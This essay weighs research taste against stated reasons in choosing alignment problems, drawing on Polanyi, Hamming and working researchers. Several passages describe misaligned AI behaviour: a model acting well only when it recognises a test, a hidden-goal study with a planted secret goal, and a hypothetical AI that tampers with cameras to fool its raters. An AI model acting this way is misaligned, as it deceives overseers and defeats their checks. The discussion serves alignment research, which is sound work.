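# Research taste and stated reasons in choosing AI alignment problems

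## What research taste means and how alignment problems are chosen

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Some researchers train models and test how they behave, others try to explain what happens inside neural networks (interpretability), and others work on theory. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the goal as systems that do what people want without causing harm, and that people can still supervise and correct. AISI adds that methods that work on current models may fail on more capable ones. This is why much of the field's work concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

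AI safety researchers have many problems to choose from. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute published in July 2026, covers eight topics in its first two chapters alone, each wide enough to occupy many teams. At the leading companies, humans still seem to choose which problems to work on. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment by the evaluation group METR, which found no evidence that any of four frontier AI labs relied on AI agents to set research agendas. Strong researchers often say they choose by "research taste", a judgment they cannot fully put into words. Their colleagues, managers and funders can trust that judgment or ask for reasons they can check.

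### Why the choice is hard

Engineers usually learn which problems were worth solving by building something and watching it run. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why alignment researchers mostly cannot do this. Researchers who make models more capable get quick feedback by training a model, scoring it on a benchmark, changing the training and repeating. The equivalent test for alignment would be to deploy a model and see whether it takes harmful actions its developers never intended, but nobody can safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious damage. Researchers therefore measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and have to judge how far the results carry over.

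A stand-in measure can fail without researchers noticing. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misbehaviour was 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's interpretability researchers then partly suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recounts the episode. Anyone who had dropped a line of research because of the 0% figure would have been misled.

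Researchers in other sciences also pursue wrong ideas, sometimes for decades. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. That delay did little harm, but a developer who wrongly concludes that an AI system is safe may release it before anyone runs the experiment that exposes the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues say human judgment is systematically flawed on some tasks, including deciding which research directions deserve effort. They support this with historical cases, but they did not measure anyone's judgment.

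Testing a research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback on only a few ideas a year, as Chris Olah, a founder of modern interpretability, observes in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). Some ideas are much quicker to test. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, said in the interview *How I select alignment research projects* (2024) that he can often try one within a day, sometimes with a few messages to a model. But such a quick test shows only that a model does something interesting. It can take years to learn whether that behavior matters for the safety of much stronger systems.

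### What the word covers

Researchers define taste differently. For Olah, it is roughly the ability to choose good problems. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, applies the term in *My Research Process* (2025) to every open-ended decision in a project, including telling a meaningful anomaly from noise. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results.

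The term "research taste" is more useful in its broad sense, meaning the ability to judge, before anyone knows the outcome, which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing. It includes problem choice, which is deciding what to work on, and experimental taste, which is the judgment researchers use to design and interpret experiments once they have settled on a problem.

A careful experimenter can easily spend a year on a question that does not matter, and someone who is good at choosing questions can get the controls wrong. Mistakes in an experiment may also show up sooner than mistakes in choosing a problem, sometimes the same afternoon. Jaffe and Sherburn test only experimental taste. They give every participant the same problem, and they built their tasks to be easy to check. Their results bear on problem choice only if skill at experiments carries over to choosing problems.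 Nanda thinks it does, at least partly, because he regards good judgment as a fairly general skill.

Research taste need not be unspoken. On LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish and argue, *Research Taste* (Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, 2025) defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Nanda's definition also includes a researcher's explicit understanding of the field, which can support or overrule a gut feeling. On his account, researchers can explain some of their taste but not all of it.

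The part of research taste that is hard to explain is tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully state, such as how to recognise a face. Young (2026), in *How to Learn Taste*, argues that taste is largely tacit, because the rules people write down cover few cases and have too many exceptions to be much help. Only this tacit part is in dispute, since nobody objects to researchers explaining what they can.

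Stated reasons are an explicit account of why someone chose a problem, which others can examine. Good ones make the choice legible, meaning that an outsider can easily understand, check and argue with it. Legibility does not determine whether the choice is right. In alignment, stated reasons usually take the form of a theory of impact, also called a theory of change, which lays out the steps by which a piece of research would lead to a better outcome.

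### How researchers and funders choose now

Most working researchers mix hunches and reasons. Perez sometimes works top-down, starting from a problem he wants to solve and looking for an approach. He also works bottom-up, when he notices that a technique seems to be working and continues by "following my nose", often with only a loose idea of what the result would be good for. In that case he develops the theory of change during the project. After about a day of experiments, he writes up the results and the motivation, sends the document to colleagues, and uses their reactions to help decide whether to continue. He warns junior researchers against a purely bottom-up approach unless they have a mentor to check the direction.

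Other researchers start from a list of heuristics. Dane Sherburn, who later co-wrote *TasteVal*, used eleven, which Orpheus16 and danesherbs set out in *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (2023). The first is whether he can tell himself a believable story in which the project reduces existential risk from AI.

Funders want applicants to state their reasons in writing. The Alignment Project, a £27 million fund that AISI runs with other governments, companies and charities, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in its first round. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) gave applicants 500 words to describe their problem and suggested that they say why it mattered and how they would solve it. The assessment criteria included "pathways for impact". Assessors shortlisted 101 proposals. Those applicants worked with AISI staff to "sharpen their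 theory of change", in the words of AISI's announcement, before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. A researcher with superb taste who could not explain their choice of problem would have struggled. The process still left some room for trust in the person, since the form also asked for up to five earlier pieces of work and assessors weighed the team's record.

### Two projects and six months

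Suppose a researcher has six months and two projects in mind. Both resemble real ones that the DeepMind team describe.

In the hidden-goal project, one group trains a language model to pursue a secret goal, and a separate group that does not know the goal tries to work it out. The Assistant project begins with a vague question, "What is the Assistant?" The Assistant is the helpful character that a chatbot presents to its users. The researcher would look around inside a model to see what they find.

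A theory of impact for the hidden-goal project might run as follows.

1. A future AI system could acquire a goal that its developers did not intend, and conceal it.
2. Developers who found the goal before release could retrain the system or hold it back.
3. Nobody has that future system to practise on, but researchers can plant a goal in a current model, and then they know the right answer.
4. Methods that uncover planted goals will also tend to uncover goals that arise by themselves.
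5. Developers will use those methods in their checks before release.

The search for the planted goal is a proxy task, a measurable task used to check whether research is moving towards a goal that researchers cannot measure directly. Because the chain of reasoning is written down, a critic can challenge a particular link. The fourth looks weakest, since a goal planted last week may be much easier to find than one that grew over months of training. The DeepMind team warn that models with deliberately implanted behaviours are so artificial that a study of them could end up describing quirks that do not generalise, and they ask for an especially convincing justification for such projects. The researcher need not abandon the project over this criticism, but might spend the first month finding out whether the methods also work on a goal that arose by accident.

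The same researcher might say of the Assistant project, "This feels promising. There's something odd about that character, and I don't think anyone has looked at it properly." Nanda gives "This anomaly seems important" and "This feels like a rabbit hole" as examples of how intuition feels. A colleague may or may not share the feeling, and there is little to argue with either way. If pressed for a theory of impact, the researcher could at this stage only make up a guess, perhaps that understanding the character would help developers stop users from tricking a model out of it.

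The Assistant project, which Christina Lu led with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic as mentor, went well. The team spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal, then noticed that the main direction of variation in their data on the model's internal activity seemed to correspond to the Assistant character. That gave them their first specific question to test, which was whether holding the model at the Assistant end of that direction made it harder to manipulate without making it less capable. The DeepMind team, summarising Lindsey's approach, write that the project might have produced nothing if Lu's team had insisted on a proxy task from the start. This is a single case, however, and people tell it because it worked. Researchers seldom write up explorations that fail after two months, so this one doesn't show how often such a hunch turns out to be right.

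A committee comparing the two projects on paper would very likely fund the search for hidden goals. Defenders of taste would object that this project is easier to explain but not necessarily better.

### The argument for trusting taste

Behind that answer is an argument in four steps.

1. Good problem choices use more than the chooser can state.
2. Experienced researchers' unstated judgments are better than chance, and better than explicit procedures such as checklists and scoring forms.
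3. Demanding reasons degrades those judgments, or selects against the best of them.
4. So colleagues, managers and funders should not demand reasons.

The comparison with explicit procedures matters a lot because taste that only beat chance might still do worse than a decent checklist, and a funder would then be better off using the checklist.

Demanding reasons could do harm in two ways, and either could happen without the other. The demand might change what a researcher thinks. Someone who has to justify the Assistant project may lose hold of the hunch and drift towards whatever is easiest to put into words. The demand might also change which projects get done without changing anyone's mind, because committees keep passing over those that are hard to explain. Psychologists can look for the first effect in a laboratory, while the second would show up in funders' records. Defenders of taste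 also worry about confabulation, which is sincerely giving a reason that did not actually cause the choice. A funder who receives a confabulated reason learns nothing about why the researcher chose the problem.

How well readers can judge the stated reasons also matters. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, an essay from the same online community, argues that without a mature science of AI, it is prohibitively difficult to build a bureaucracy that reliably distinguishes real solutions from fake ones. If so, reviewers may reward explanations for being fluent. But funders who ask for no reasons face the same difficulty. A reader responding to *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay on LessWrong, pointed out that it is hard to decide whom to fund if good work stays illegible for years.

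Each step meets an objection, and later sections cover the evidence. Critics say that what the chooser cannot state may be habit, fashion or motivated reasoning (reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach) rather than knowledge. Researchers who get a handful of verdicts a year have had little chance to learn calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen, and the famous ones may have been lucky. Having to give reasons may improve a judgment by exposing its gaps, and may weed out more bad projects than good ones. Even if taste is real and fragile, a funder who agrees to trust it still has to decide whose taste to trust. This is awkward because *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that experienced safety researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time before discussing them.

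## Polanyi's argument for tacit judgment and the dispute over planned science

The idea that scientists choose good problems partly through knowledge they can't fully state comes largely from Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a Hungarian-born physical chemist who became a philosopher. He developed it during a political dispute in Britain in the 1930s and 1940s over whether scientists should choose their own problems or work on those that society most needed solved. Many prominent British scientists leaned left and favoured the second approach, known as planning. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal, a Communist, made the fullest case for it.

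### Bernal's case for planning research

In his essay *The Social Function of Science*, which preceded his book of the same name, Bernal (1938) built his case on hunger, disease and war. He saw no technical reason why anyone should still go hungry. He blamed most disease on poor food and living conditions, and expected a serious, well-funded research effort to find the causes of the rest. He thought that neglecting valuable research led to deaths and was only one step away from letting people starve.

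British science in the 1930s lacked the money and organization to make that effort. Rose and Rose (2017), in *Red Scientist*, report Bernal's estimate that the country spent at most 0.1% of its national product on research, against 0.6% in the United States. Kerr (1939), reviewing *The Social Function of Science*, picked out Bernal's complaints that universities did not coordinate their research and that biology and social research went short because industry paid for physical science, where it expected a return. Bernal also complained that the grant system ruled out long projects and that researchers got ahead by publishing a lot. In a passage that Athene Donald quotes in Occam's Typewriter's *How Much Does the Scientific Ecosystem Change over Time?* (2025), he describes how a branch of research gets help because somebody knows the Prime Minister.

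Even without central planning, companies, grant-givers and well-connected people already influenced which problems got attention, and they seldom had to explain their choices. Tyabji (1999), in *Science or Society?*, attributes to Bernal the point that research serves the aims of the people who fund it. Planning would at least bring those aims into the open. A reviewer in *The Spectator* (1949) summed up Bernal's position as the view that research could be free and efficient only with some central planning, and that the planning had to be democratic.

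Bernal did not want officials to give scientists orders. He wrote that in science at its best, "Not orders, but advice, determine action". He also accepted that science produces radical changes nobody can predict. His argument was weakest on the Soviet Union, where he believed science was already doing its proper job. In *The Organisation of Man's Future* (1939), The Spectator's reviewer admired Bernal's book and thought four-fifths of its criticisms just, but found him too trusting of organisation and too charitable about how little Soviet science had achieved.

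### The reply, and the Soviet example

In Moscow in 1935, the Soviet theorist Nikolai Bukharin told Polanyi that pure science was an illusion peculiar to capitalist countries. He said Soviet scientists could study whatever they liked and would inevitably choose problems that helped the Five-Year Plan. Steven Shapin recounts the meeting in the London Review of Books and adds that Polanyi recognised the same programme when he read Bernal's book in 1939.

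Polanyi and the Oxford zoologist John Baker each published a criticism of the book that year. With the botanist Arthur Tansley, they founded the Society for Freedom in Science, whose members all signed five propositions. One was that universities should let researchers choose their own problems and decide whether to work alone or together. The Society for Freedom in Science (1953) accepted, however, that controlled teamwork was "essential for some problems".

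Polanyi's main objection to planning was that nobody can foresee where research will lead. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) recalled a BBC panel in January 1945 where he and Bertrand Russell were asked what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any. Within months the first atomic bomb exploded, and Polanyi took it to be an application of Einstein's equation for mass and energy. If he and Russell could not see the use forty years on, Einstein could hardly have chosen his problem with it in mind. The example is weaker than it looks, because the theory of fission does not require relativity, as the Los Alamos physicist Robert Serber later pointed out. A lot of useful science did come from people who had no use in mind, but that does not show that researchers cannot choose sensibly when they have one.

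Soviet genetics gave the Society its most powerful example. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist with political backing, rejected Mendel's genetics and promoted his own theory of heredity. He and his allies attacked the geneticists at a conference in 1939, and after another conference in 1948 the authorities suppressed genetics throughout the country. By then Nikolai Vavilov, the leading Soviet geneticist, had died in prison. *Papers on the Soviet Genetics Controversy* (Dale, Fisher and Baker, 1949) includes the letter in which Sir Henry Dale, a former president of the Royal Society, resigned from the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Bernal gave the Soviet side the benefit of the doubt. Even Sheehan, who defends Bernal's politics, thinks he should have handled the affair better (*J D Bernal*, 2006).

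Lysenko's backers, though, not only planned research but also decided which theory was true and silenced people who disagreed. A funder who asks applicants to explain their choice of problem does neither, so the affair is poor evidence about the effects of asking. It is better evidence for a narrower worry of the Society's, that schemers have the advantage when politicians control scientific jobs, because politicians cannot judge scientific merit.

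### The survey of neglected subjects

In the summer of 1945 British officials took a gentler approach, asking the Royal Society to list subjects that universities were neglecting. Sir Charles Darwin, a physicist and grandson of the naturalist, signed the memorandum. The University Grants Committee, which sent it, feared that universities followed fashion in making appointments and left important subjects short of staff.

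Polanyi thought the exercise pointless at best. He wrote to one of the Royal Society's secretaries that a university should appoint the most eminent scientist it could attract, whatever the subject. Manchester had filled its physics chair that way with Arthur Schuster, Ernest Rutherford, Lawrence Bragg and Patrick Blackett. Each worked in what was then a rare branch of physics.

The committees drew up their lists anyway. Polanyi helped write the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial, and Darwin himself called the reports "rather disappointing". After a year the Royal Society sent the universities a letter singling out seven recommendations for new schools of research. The chemists had asked for a strong school of analytical chemistry. Polanyi was professor of physical chemistry at Manchester, but nobody there ever mentioned this to him.

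Polanyi compared the episode to the discovery of an impossibility in physics. He thought it showed that a central authority cannot effectively improve on the way scientists move towards promising fields by themselves. One failed survey is not enough to support that conclusion, especially when the account comes from a participant who had opposed it from the start. The universities seem to have ignored the lists, so nobody found out whether the advice was any good. Polanyi's own remedy also needs someone to judge who is eminent. Still, some of the best-qualified scientists in the country tried to say which subjects deserved more attention and came up with strikingly little. They may have known more than they could put into a list, or they may not have known which subjects to choose.

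### How tacit knowing works

Polanyi thought scientists could never fully explain why their problems deserved money, and he gave his reasons in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). A planner could ask for such an explanation even while accepting that discoveries surprise everyone.

Polanyi began with attention. Someone hammering a nail feels the handle press against the palm but attends to the nail. Polanyi called the feeling in the palm subsidiary awareness and the attention to the nail focal awareness, and said that the person attends from the feeling to the nail. People recognise a face in the same way. They rely on the eyes, nose and mouth to see whose face it is, but usually can't say what about those features identified the person. If they turn their attention to the separate features, they may stop seeing the face as a whole, as a pianist may stumble when she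 starts thinking about her fingers.

Written rules do not fill the gap. Polanyi worked out the physics of staying upright on a bicycle: the rider steers into each fall, along a curve that depends on the speed and the angle of lean. Few cyclists know this, and a beginner who learned the formula would still fall off. He had also watched a Hungarian factory struggle for a year to get one flawless light bulb out of an imported machine, while an identical machine ran perfectly well in Germany. (The political scientist James C. Scott later made a similar case for practical knowledge against state planners.)

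Polanyi extended the account to discovery through a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*: a person who knows what they are looking for has no problem to solve, and a person who doesn't know cannot look for it. Polanyi answered that a scientist who sees a good problem is already using scattered clues to attend to a whole that nobody has made out yet, and can sense whether they are getting closer to it. For example, the followers of Copernicus insisted for some 140 years before Newton that the Earth really goes round the Sun, though they could not have listed the discoveries that would support them. This part of the theory is closest to research taste, because Polanyi thought scientists choose problems by this kind of foreknowledge.

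Novices have to learn such a skill from someone who already has it. Polanyi described a medical student listening to a radiologist discuss chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart, the ribs and a few blotches. After some weeks of looking and listening, the student begins to see the lungs, and later the scars and signs of disease. The radiologist's talk helps, though it would mean little without the pictures.

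In *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi allowed that analysing a skilled performance can paralyse it for a while, but said that practice can then restore it in a better form. So his theory doesn't imply that a researcher who explains a hunch will lose it.

### The republic of science

In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi used his account of individual judgment to argue for the freedom of the whole scientific community. He imagined a group of helpers finishing a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If they divide the pieces and work separately, they make little progress, because few of any one person's pieces fit together. If one person directs them all, the group can do no better than that person could alone. They do best when they work in sight of each other and everyone watches for the opening created by the last piece. Polanyi called this mutual adjustment, and scientists do it by reading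 one another's results. Each scientist looks for a problem that is neither too hard nor too easy for them, which Polanyi thought would also be the problem that excited them most.

Fehér points out in *Science and Liberalism* that Polanyi's jigsaw analogy shows at most that outside direction is unnecessary. Polanyi needed a further argument to show that such direction is harmful.

The freedom he wanted also came with a lot of supervision. What he called scientific opinion, the shared judgment of the profession, controls appointments, journals and textbooks, and today it also works through peer review of grants. Polanyi listed three criteria by which scientists judge a contribution:

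- Plausibility: whether the claim fits what scientists currently believe about the world.
- Scientific value, which combines accuracy, importance to the wider system of knowledge, and the intrinsic interest of the subject.
- Originality: how much the result should surprise other scientists.

Requiring work to be plausible and valuable makes researchers conform, while rewarding originality encourages them to dissent. No one can apply these criteria to the whole of science, but scientists can judge their own specialty and the ones next to it. Polanyi believed that these overlapping areas form a chain from astronomy to medicine, which keeps standards roughly uniform.

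Polanyi illustrated how scientific opinion works with a 1947 report by Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist. It described simple experiments in which hydrogen atoms gave a metal wire far more energy than anyone thought possible. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiments, but they didn't believe the result, and nobody bothered to repeat it. As far as Polanyi could tell, they lost nothing by ignoring it.

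Polanyi's own work had once been treated the same way. As a young man he proposed a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, and chemists dismissed it for decades because it clashed with accepted ideas about the forces between atoms. The theory turned out to be largely right. In *The Potential Theory of Adsorption* (1963), Polanyi said the mistake was unavoidable, because nonsense would overrun science if scientists did not enforce their current views.

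In Polanyi's account, mature scientists were free to choose their own problems, but no one had to trust a lone researcher's taste. Colleagues who knew the area could refuse to hire, publish or believe a scientist who chose badly.

### Whether alignment meets his conditions

Polanyi restricted his argument to academic science, excluding industrial and government laboratories, and he accepted that scientists may willingly turn to tasks of public interest in an emergency. Elsewhere he distinguished sharply between pure science, which develops by its own logic, and technology, which serves an outside purpose. He observed that candles, gas burners and electric lamps all give light but share hardly any principles. Fehér reads him as thinking that outside direction did no harm to applied work.

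Much of alignment research falls outside those limits. AI companies and government bodies such as AISI do or fund much of it, and its goal comes from outside science. A researcher who discovers something deep about neural networks has done good science, but has not advanced alignment unless the discovery helps someone make a system safer. People who expect dangerous systems within a few years would also call the situation an emergency. Interpretability is a partial exception because some of it resembles pure science.

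Wider society has also moved away from Polanyi's view. Pielke's *In Retrospect* (2014) notes that politicians across the political spectrum, including a conservative Republican senator, now share Bernal's demand for useful research. Shapin argues in the London Review of Books that Polanyi watched for threats from the left and did not foresee how far commercial interests would decide what scientists could study.

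Polanyi's system also depends on a scientific opinion that deserves its authority. Where there is none, he wrote, research stagnates and people build reputations on "commonplace achievements or mere empty boasts". Alignment may not have one yet, given how seldom the experienced researchers tested by Baig, Joren and Benton agreed. Reviewers in older fields also disagree about proposals, so this isn't conclusive. But researchers in an older field can eventually recognize bad choices by comparing them with a large stock of solid results.

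The jigsaw is also a poor analogy for alignment because a player can see at once whether a piece fits, while alignment researchers can believe that a piece fits when it doesn't. Anyone who saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 score 0% for misbehaviour might have made that mistake. Researchers also can't adjust to results that a company keeps to itself.

Alignment researchers argue in public and take up each other's results quickly, as Polanyi wanted, so the points above don't make Bernal right about their field. Polanyi's account of tacit skill applies easily to alignment, because engineers and doctors have such skills as much as physicists do, but his case for leaving scientists alone would need much more argument to apply there.

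### From building lasers to choosing problems

Polanyi argued mostly from examples, many of them his own experiences. The British sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories pass on skills in practice. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he followed physicists who were trying to copy a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from published articles alone. Those who succeeded had been in touch with people who already had one, and some failed even with that help. This was partly because of secrecy, but physicists also did not know everything that made their own lasers work. For example, the electrical leads to one electrode had to be short, and a builder could get this right or wrong without realising that it mattered.

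Collins later distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret or have never noticed it. The length of the leads is an example, since anyone could write it down once somebody had noticed it. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Engineers can write rules for balancing and build a machine that follows them, but a person can't learn to ride by reading the rules. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it only by living among those who have it. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, which requires understanding what local drivers expect.

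Research taste is probably a mixture of relational and collective knowledge. A researcher who feels that a project will stall may be half-remembering similar projects that did, and a persistent colleague could draw this out of them in an afternoon. A sense of which results would be important looks more like collective knowledge. Newcomers absorb it from the people around them, along with the community's fashions.

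Collins could tell which laser builders had the know-how because their lasers worked, but a researcher who picks a problem for its importance may wait years to learn whether the choice was right, or never find out. The difficulty of putting a judgment into words is not evidence that it is sound, since astrologers also learn from masters and can't fully explain how they read a chart.

Polanyi likened scientific judgment to that of wine tasters and medical diagnosticians. Doctors find out from later tests, and sometimes from a post-mortem, that they were wrong, but wine judges get no such correction. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008), Robert Hodgson reported that when judges at the California State Fair unknowingly tasted the same wine three times from the same bottle, only about one in ten scored it consistently enough to keep it within a single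 medal class.

Polanyi and Collins therefore give good support to the claim that skilled researchers know more than they can say. They give much less support to a second claim that trusting taste requires: that experienced people's unstated judgments of importance are better than chance and better than a decent checklist. Polanyi relied on scientific opinion to correct bad judgments over time. The physicists who ignored Rayleigh seem to have been right, but the chemists who dismissed Polanyi used the same sort of judgment and were wrong, and it took decades of further research to show it.

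## What Hamming and working AI researchers say about taste

Polanyi thought scientists could never fully explain why they chose a problem. Richard Hamming, an American mathematician best known for error-correcting codes, spent decades pressing them to try. He had run the computers at Los Alamos while Fermi, Feynman and Bethe did the physics, and he admitted he envied them. He wanted to know what made them different, and he kept asking during thirty years at Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company. Hamming (1986) gave his answers to about 200 researchers in *You And Your Research*, a talk Olah recommends to people who want better taste.

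### The lunch-table questions

Hamming used to eat lunch with the Bell Labs physicists. When the best of them left, he moved to the chemists' table and asked what the important problems in their field were. About a week later he asked which important problems they were working on. Some time after that he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work was not important and would not lead to anything important, and he then had to find somewhere else to eat.

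That autumn one of the chemists, Dave McCall, told Hamming he had thought about the question all summer but hadn't changed his research. A couple of months later McCall became head of his department, and he later joined the National Academy of Engineering. Hamming never heard of the others again. Hamming told the story to show that scientists should ask themselves what matters. But since McCall hadn't changed his research, the question may have helped him in some other way. Or he may have been the most thoughtful person at the table, which would explain both why the question bothered him and why he was promoted.

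Hamming considered a problem important only if it had large consequences and a researcher had a "reasonable attack" on it. Nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, though any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, because nobody knew how to begin. By this standard, "make very capable AI systems safe" does not qualify, however much depends on it, but searching for a planted goal in a current model might, because a researcher could start on it next week.

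Hamming thought that great scientists keep in mind 10 to 20 important problems that they don't yet know how to attack. When they see that a new idea bears on one of them, they drop everything else. He set aside Friday afternoons, about a tenth of his working time, for what he called great thoughts, such as how computers would change science. At the time, scientists did nine experiments in the laboratory for every one on a computer, and he told his company's vice presidents that the proportions would reverse. He also noticed that colleagues who kept their office doors closed got more done each day, but ten years later were working on slightly the wrong things. He admitted he couldn't show that the closed door was the cause.

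People who want researchers to state their reasons can cite Hamming. A manager could ask every member of a team for a list of important problems and a line of attack on each. Hamming also disliked it when scientists kept quiet in a meeting and filed a report three weeks after the decision. He wanted them to stand up and give their reasons while they could still affect the outcome.

Hamming never explained how to tell a reasonable attack from a hopeless one, and he declined to define significant work, telling his audience "you know what I mean". He believed creative ideas come from the subconscious, and that scientists get them by thinking about one problem so long that their minds have nothing else to work on.

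Defenders of taste can point to Hamming's story about Bill Pfann, who came to his office with a vague idea and a few equations. Pfann knew little mathematics and explained himself badly, and his own department thought little of him. Hamming found the problem interesting, did some of the mathematics and taught him to use the computer. The idea was zone melting, in which a heating coil moves along a metal bar and sweeps the impurities to one end, and it proved essential for making transistors. A committee that wanted a clear written case would probably have turned Pfann down. But Hamming's judgment of people was not reliable. He said he would have fired Albert Clogston, but Clogston's manager kept him on, and Clogston later invented an improved cable and had a steady stream of good ideas after that.

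Hamming later put more weight on what he could not explain. In *Learning to Learn* (1995), he told graduate students that "style cannot be put into words". By style he meant whatever separates scientists who do significant work from colleagues who work just as hard. He planned to give examples and let the students infer the rest, like a running coach who can comment on someone's stride but can't run the mile for them. He also warned that his own methods would not make him successful if he were starting again, because each generation needs a different style. A funder who trusts a senior researcher's taste may therefore be relying on judgment formed on problems that no longer matter. In alignment, taste could become outdated within a few years, as new models replace the ones that people learned on.

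### How Hamming dealt with luck

Hamming disagreed with the many people who told him that great science was a matter of luck. He thought luck decides which discovery a prepared scientist makes, but not whether they make one. He argued that Einstein and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had each done too many great things for it to be chance. He also said he knew at Los Alamos that Feynman would win a Nobel Prize, though he did not know what for.

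An audience member objected that Hamming had skipped over the circumstances that took him to Chicago, Los Alamos and Bell Labs. Hamming conceded some luck, but replied that he couldn't know whether other paths would have turned out worse. Nobody else can know either, so his career can't show how much his habits contributed. Repeated success is also weaker evidence than he suggested. He said that knowledge and opportunity grow like compound interest, so one early stroke of luck could help produce the later successes. His advice to study successes and ignore failures adds survivorship bias, because it leaves out people who followed the same habits and got nowhere.

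### Christiano's failure stories

Alignment researchers have written down their own methods, some in much more detail than Hamming. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes how he does theoretical work on AI systems that might deceive their developers or resist correction. He alternates between thinking of a training method that might prevent this and trying to tell a plausible story in which the method fails. If he finds such a story, he changes the method or looks for a new one. The failure does not have to be likely, because he wants a method that works in the worst case.

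In one of Christiano's examples, an AI predicts what its cameras will show if it follows a given plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks the plan that should get the best rating. In his failure story, the AI understands the world better than the people rating the videos, and it finds a plan that secretly tampers with the cameras so that they show something pleasing but false. He knew of nothing that ruled this out, so he rejected the method.

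Writing the stories down also lets him catch mistakes he couldn't find if he had only a bad feeling about a training method. In one story, an AI predicted everything, including human behaviour, by simulating atoms. He later saw that this was impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. He then found a less extreme version that still seemed to work.

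Christiano cannot say exactly what makes a story plausible. He calls the definition "pretty vague" and says people learn to judge such stories by repeatedly making them more precise. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how he could tell when a story was compelling enough that he should go back to designing algorithms. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until proven otherwise. Shah later concluded that the method required a fair amount of intuition and that he could not yet use it himself. Shah had read a procedure with worked examples, and its author was answering his questions, so his difficulty is fairly good evidence that the text left out some of the skill.

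Christiano also relied on intuition when deciding to work this way at all. He guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story, and said the optimistic end of that range came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". Although he could not fully justify these odds, stating them let other people argue that they were too high, as several did.

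### Perez's quick experiments

Perez, whose work is mostly experimental, told his interviewers, "I don't think I have particularly strong or great alignment intuitions." He relies on quick experiments and on the judgment of the people around him, and he can state most of his rules. He is wary of a project if each experiment takes more than a day, and more so if the first result would take a month to prepare for. He makes exceptions for very good ideas, and suggests that training models on human feedback may have been one. When he sends colleagues a plan, the most useful reply is often that the project would not matter much even if it succeeded.

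He still acts on hunches. In one project he was paying contractors to write questions that would reveal whether a model had undesirable aims, such as seeking power. Each round took about a week. He felt strongly that language models should be able to write the questions, and one Friday he told his collaborators he would spend the weekend trying. By the end of the weekend he had working tests, and the approach eventually produced hundreds. He didn't need to defend the hunch to anyone, because he could check it in two days. However, the hunch was about how to do a project he had already chosen, not which project to choose.

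A critic commenting on the interview thought Perez was a poor example to follow. The critic argued that a researcher who starts from what is quick and what other people are discussing will reliably publish, but will mostly do work that someone else would have done anyway. Perez answered that they probably disagreed about whether alignment is short of ideas or short of people to carry them out. If it is short of ideas, his method looks much weaker, because he gets his sense of what matters largely from colleagues.

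### Training an intuition

Nanda compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network, which performs badly at first and improves by adjusting to many examples. A mentor's advice works like labelled training data, and teaches the same thing faster than doing the research and waiting to see what happens. He suggests that junior researchers predict what their mentor will say before asking, and work out what they missed whenever the answer surprises them.

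On his account, intuition is only one part of taste. Another is a conceptual framework, which in his field includes knowing how language models work and what each technique can show. A third is a strategic picture of which questions matter and what people have already tried. The framework and the strategic picture are the parts that researchers can explain, and they can learn much of both from papers and conversation. A good framework sometimes also lets a researcher say why a hunch felt right. (Such an explanation could also be a confabulation.)

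Nanda adds conviction, the confidence that keeps someone going through setbacks, and warns that people usually acquire it long before their intuitions are any good. He therefore advises them to write down predictions and check them. Feedback on problem choice is so slow that their intuition gets the least practice at choosing problems, which is the judgment funders would have to trust. Nanda thinks his recommendations have a decent hit rate, but he gives no count, and he later changed his research programme.

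Olah's five exercises are attempts to get around this shortage of feedback. In the first, researchers write down a list of ideas, ask a mentor they respect to rate each one from 1 to 10, and discuss the ratings they still disagree with after some thought. A mentor could rate thirty ideas in an afternoon, which is more than most people could test in several years. Olah accepts that this feedback is worse than trying the idea, but thinks that getting far more of it makes up for the loss. The other exercises are:

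- noticing when someone else tries an idea the researcher has had, and comparing the result with what they expected
- interviewing other researchers about how they pick problems
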